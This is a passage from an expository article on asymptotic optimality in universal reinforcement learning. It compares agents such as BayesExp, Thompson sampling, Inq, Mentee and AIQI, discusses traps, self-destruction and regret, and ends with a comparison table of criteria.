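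### Agents with added exploration

Taking random actions at a falling rate is not enough to guarantee optimal behaviour in the long run. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t, in an environment where some feature is visible only at exponentially rare steps. If those steps are 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of them at which the agent explores is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 over its whole life.

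Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp decides when to explore by its expected information gain, which is the expected relative entropy between its posterior weights after exploring and its current weights. Learning which of two equally likely environments is true gains one bit, while an action that has the same effect in both gains nothing. When the expected gain exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to 0, BayesExp explores for a whole effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the remaining discount weight. Otherwise it follows the Bayes-optimal policy. If the entropy of the initial weights is finite, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so it explores less often over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

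Thompson sampling, originally a method for bandits, draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows that environment's best policy for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proved that this is asymptotically optimal in mean over any countable class. In Orseau's example, the environment in which action 2 becomes profitable keeps at least its initial weight until the agent tests it. Thompson sampling therefore always has some chance of drawing that environment and trying action 2, however small the expected gain is on average.

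Thompson sampling fails the strong form of asymptotic optimality because it commits to a policy for a whole horizon. In Leike's example class of environments, a better reward may lie behind two exploratory actions. If it doesn't, the agent should turn back after the first action, but it always goes on. With γ = 1/2, its value is then at least 1/8 below optimal, and this happens infinitely often.

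Exploring this much can also lose more reward than it gains. In another of Leike's examples, arm 1 gives 1 − ε, one of n other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. With 1,000 other arms and ε = 0.01, a Bayes-optimal agent that stays with arm 1 for 1,000 steps gets 10 less reward in total than if it had always pulled the best arm, while Thompson sampling loses about 500 looking for that arm.

It remained unknown whether any policy could be strongly optimal over all computable stochastic environments until Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, presented the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. At every step Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each being the plan for m steps with the highest expected information gain. It also considers continuing expeditions that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes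 the action that a given expedition recommends with probability

the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η · (expected information gain of the expedition)

where η is a constant, and otherwise takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term is 1/2 for one step, 1/12 for two and 1/36 for three, which keeps the total probability of exploring at or below 1.

Inq never commits to an expedition, so to complete an m-step expedition it has to choose it at random m times in a row. For two steps, the probability of this is at most 1/144. This is inefficient, but it prevents the repeated drops in value that disqualify Thompson sampling. As Inq has less left to learn, its probability of exploring approaches 0, and by then it can predict the results of any course of action over a fixed horizon. The theorem requires a horizon that stays bounded, as under geometric discounting. It also requires weights with finite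 entropy, so Cohen and colleagues use 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), rescaled to add up to 1, instead of AIXI's 2^(−K(ν)).

### Experiments in grid worlds

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in grid worlds of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares, where an agent moves between squares in search of reward. According to Catt, whose thesis includes these experiments, Inq outperformed the other asymptotically optimal agents.

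In 2020 the same researchers added traps to a 10 × 10 grid and tested Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee sometimes lets the mentor choose its actions, more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches 0. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its weak mentor and more than the asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps.

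The theorems are meant for the class of all computable environments, but these experiments used a small grid, so the results illustrate the theorems without testing them at that scale. The experiment with traps is more informative because an agent with a weaker long-run guarantee did better there.

### A universal agent without a model of its environment

All the agents above maintain a mixture of environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* presents Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), which does not. For each action, AIQI predicts the return, which is the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps if it takes that action now. It rounds returns down to multiples of 1/M and predicts them with a Bayesian mixture of "return-predictors". It then takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

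AIQI learns the return from an action only H steps later, so it uses N separate mixtures in turn, with N at least H. Each mixture then has all the returns it needs by the time it makes its next prediction.

The main theorem covers a slightly relaxed version of the strong form. For any ε above 0, one can choose the parameters so that, with probability 1, the gap eventually stays below any number greater than ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's conditions allow τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104. The gap need not vanish, because AIQI never stops taking random actions. With the same parameters, AIQI also eventually comes within ε of the highest value in the mixture of the environments, which is AIXI's standard.

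The theorem assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's mixtures must include the true distribution of its returns in each environment of the class. This is circular because the returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions. Meulemans and colleagues face the same difficulty with agents that predict their own actions. One solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The theorem therefore doesn't provide an ordinary program that meets the criterion over all computable environments.

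Whenever self-optimizing policies exist, AIXI can learn from another policy's history, an ability AIQI also lacks. If AIQI watches a policy that follows a promising first move with bad ones, it learns that the first move has a low return, even though AIQI could have chosen better moves afterwards. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that, for small enough ε, AIQI can then stay more than ε below the optimum.

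### What the criterion ignores

An asymptotically optimal agent can behave arbitrarily badly for any finite time. For example, it can copy AIXI's twin, which minimises expected reward, for 20 steps and then act as Inq does. With γ_t = 2^(−t), this agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence is within one millionth of the minimum. Leike points out the tension between discounting, which gives priority to the near future, and a criterion that doesn't depend on behaviour in any finite period.

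The theorems also don't limit how long an agent may take to start behaving optimally. In the AIQI example above with two actions, random exploration takes a particular action with probability 0.0005. If the agent can discover something only by randomly taking ten particular actions in a row, each attempt has about a one in 10^33 chance of success. AIQI is certain to succeed eventually, but no actual agent would last that long.

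The agent can also meet the criterion by ruining its prospects, because the gap is between its value and the best value it can still achieve. In HeavenHell every policy is strongly optimal, since no action after the first makes any difference. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable when an agent learns in environments where mistakes can be permanent. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the summary that either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal.

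Cohen and colleagues turned this remark into a theorem. They assume that the value in the true environment never approaches 1, because an agent sure of near-maximal reward could stop exploring. Under this "No Heaven" assumption, with probability 1, every event that a strongly optimal agent could cause either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability within a fixed number of steps.

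To behave optimally in the long run, the agent must keep trying every course of action. If it stopped trying one, it would miss the reward in a computable environment where that course had just become the best. And if each attempt has at least a fixed positive chance of causing an event, infinitely many attempts make the event certain.

Suppose the perilous environment gives reward 0 forever instead of ending. Always taking action 1 has value 1/2, the highest possible, so the No Heaven assumption holds. While the agent survives, it has a 1/2 chance of being destroyed each time it takes action 2. A strongly optimal agent therefore destroys itself with probability 1, while an agent that always takes action 1 gets reward 1/2 at every step. AIQI does no better, since with τ = 0.001 it survives for an average of at most 4,000 steps even if it takes action 2 only by accident.

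Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its normal capacity, though they accept that this isn't true of a chess program. The theorem doesn't show that the agent loses anything else. A barrier around the only dangerous place, for example, would make destruction inaccessible but leave the agent all its useful options.

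Mentee avoids the problem by giving up asymptotic optimality. If its mentor knows which squares are traps, Mentee can learn about the rest of the grid without testing the traps. However, the theorem guarantees only that Mentee will do as well as the mentor.

### Regret and recoverable environments

A policy's regret over m steps is the highest expected total reward any policy could earn in the environment in those steps, minus the policy's own. If regret is sublinear, the average loss per step approaches 0 as m grows. Unlike the gap, regret includes everything the agent loses by falling into a trap, so no policy has sublinear regret in both environments of HeavenHell.

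Leike therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable. This means that if one agent follows the optimal policy for t steps, another follows the worst, and both then act optimally, the difference between their expected values approaches 0 as t grows. In a recoverable environment, a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret, provided that the discount is always positive, never increases and has a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age.

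Under geometric discounting, recoverability is a demanding assumption. If an agent with γ = 0.9 needs ten steps without reward to get back to a good position, it loses 65 per cent of its remaining value, however old it is. With a growing horizon, the share lost to the same detour shrinks as the agent ages. Leike suggests the discount function γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t. At step 10,000, half of its remaining weight lies in about the next 140 steps, and at step one million, in about the next 1,390. With a growing horizon, every environment with finitely many states is recoverable if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

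Sublinear regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality in mean. An agent that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses only 20 rewards in a million steps, yet the gap between the optimal value and its own keeps returning to at least 1/2. For most purposes, its small regret would matter more than this recurring gap.

The table compares these criteria with the earlier ones. Unless it states otherwise, the class is that of all computable environments.

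| Criterion | What it requires | Who meets it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest value in μ | A policy designed for μ | The agent would have to know μ in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy | It excludes nothing |
| Balanced Pareto optimality, or maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence | The highest weighted sum of values | AIXI, for its own weights | The result depends on the universal machine |
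| Minimax regret | The smallest worst-case shortfall in starting value | With two actions and γ_t = 2^(−t), an agent that tosses a coin at every step | Learning brings no advantage |
| Self-optimizing | A vanishing gap even after histories that the policy did not choose | Bayes-optimal policies, in ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon | No policy meets it over all computable environments |
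| Weak asymptotic optimality | An average gap that vanishes | BayesExp, if its horizon grows more slowly than its age | It ignores any finite period and losses from traps |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | An expected gap that vanishes | Thompson sampling | As for the weak form |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | A gap that vanishes with probability 1 | Inq, with a bounded horizon | As for the weak form; under No Heaven, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated |
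| Strong asymptotic ε-optimality | A gap that is eventually at most about ε | AIQI, given a grain of truth | As for the weak form; random actions never stop |
| Matching a mentor | Long-run performance at least as good as the mentor's | Mentee | The guarantee is only as good as the mentor |
| Sublinear regret | A loss per step that vanishes, counted from the start | Thompson sampling, in recoverable environments with a suitable discount | Impossible where mistakes can be permanent |
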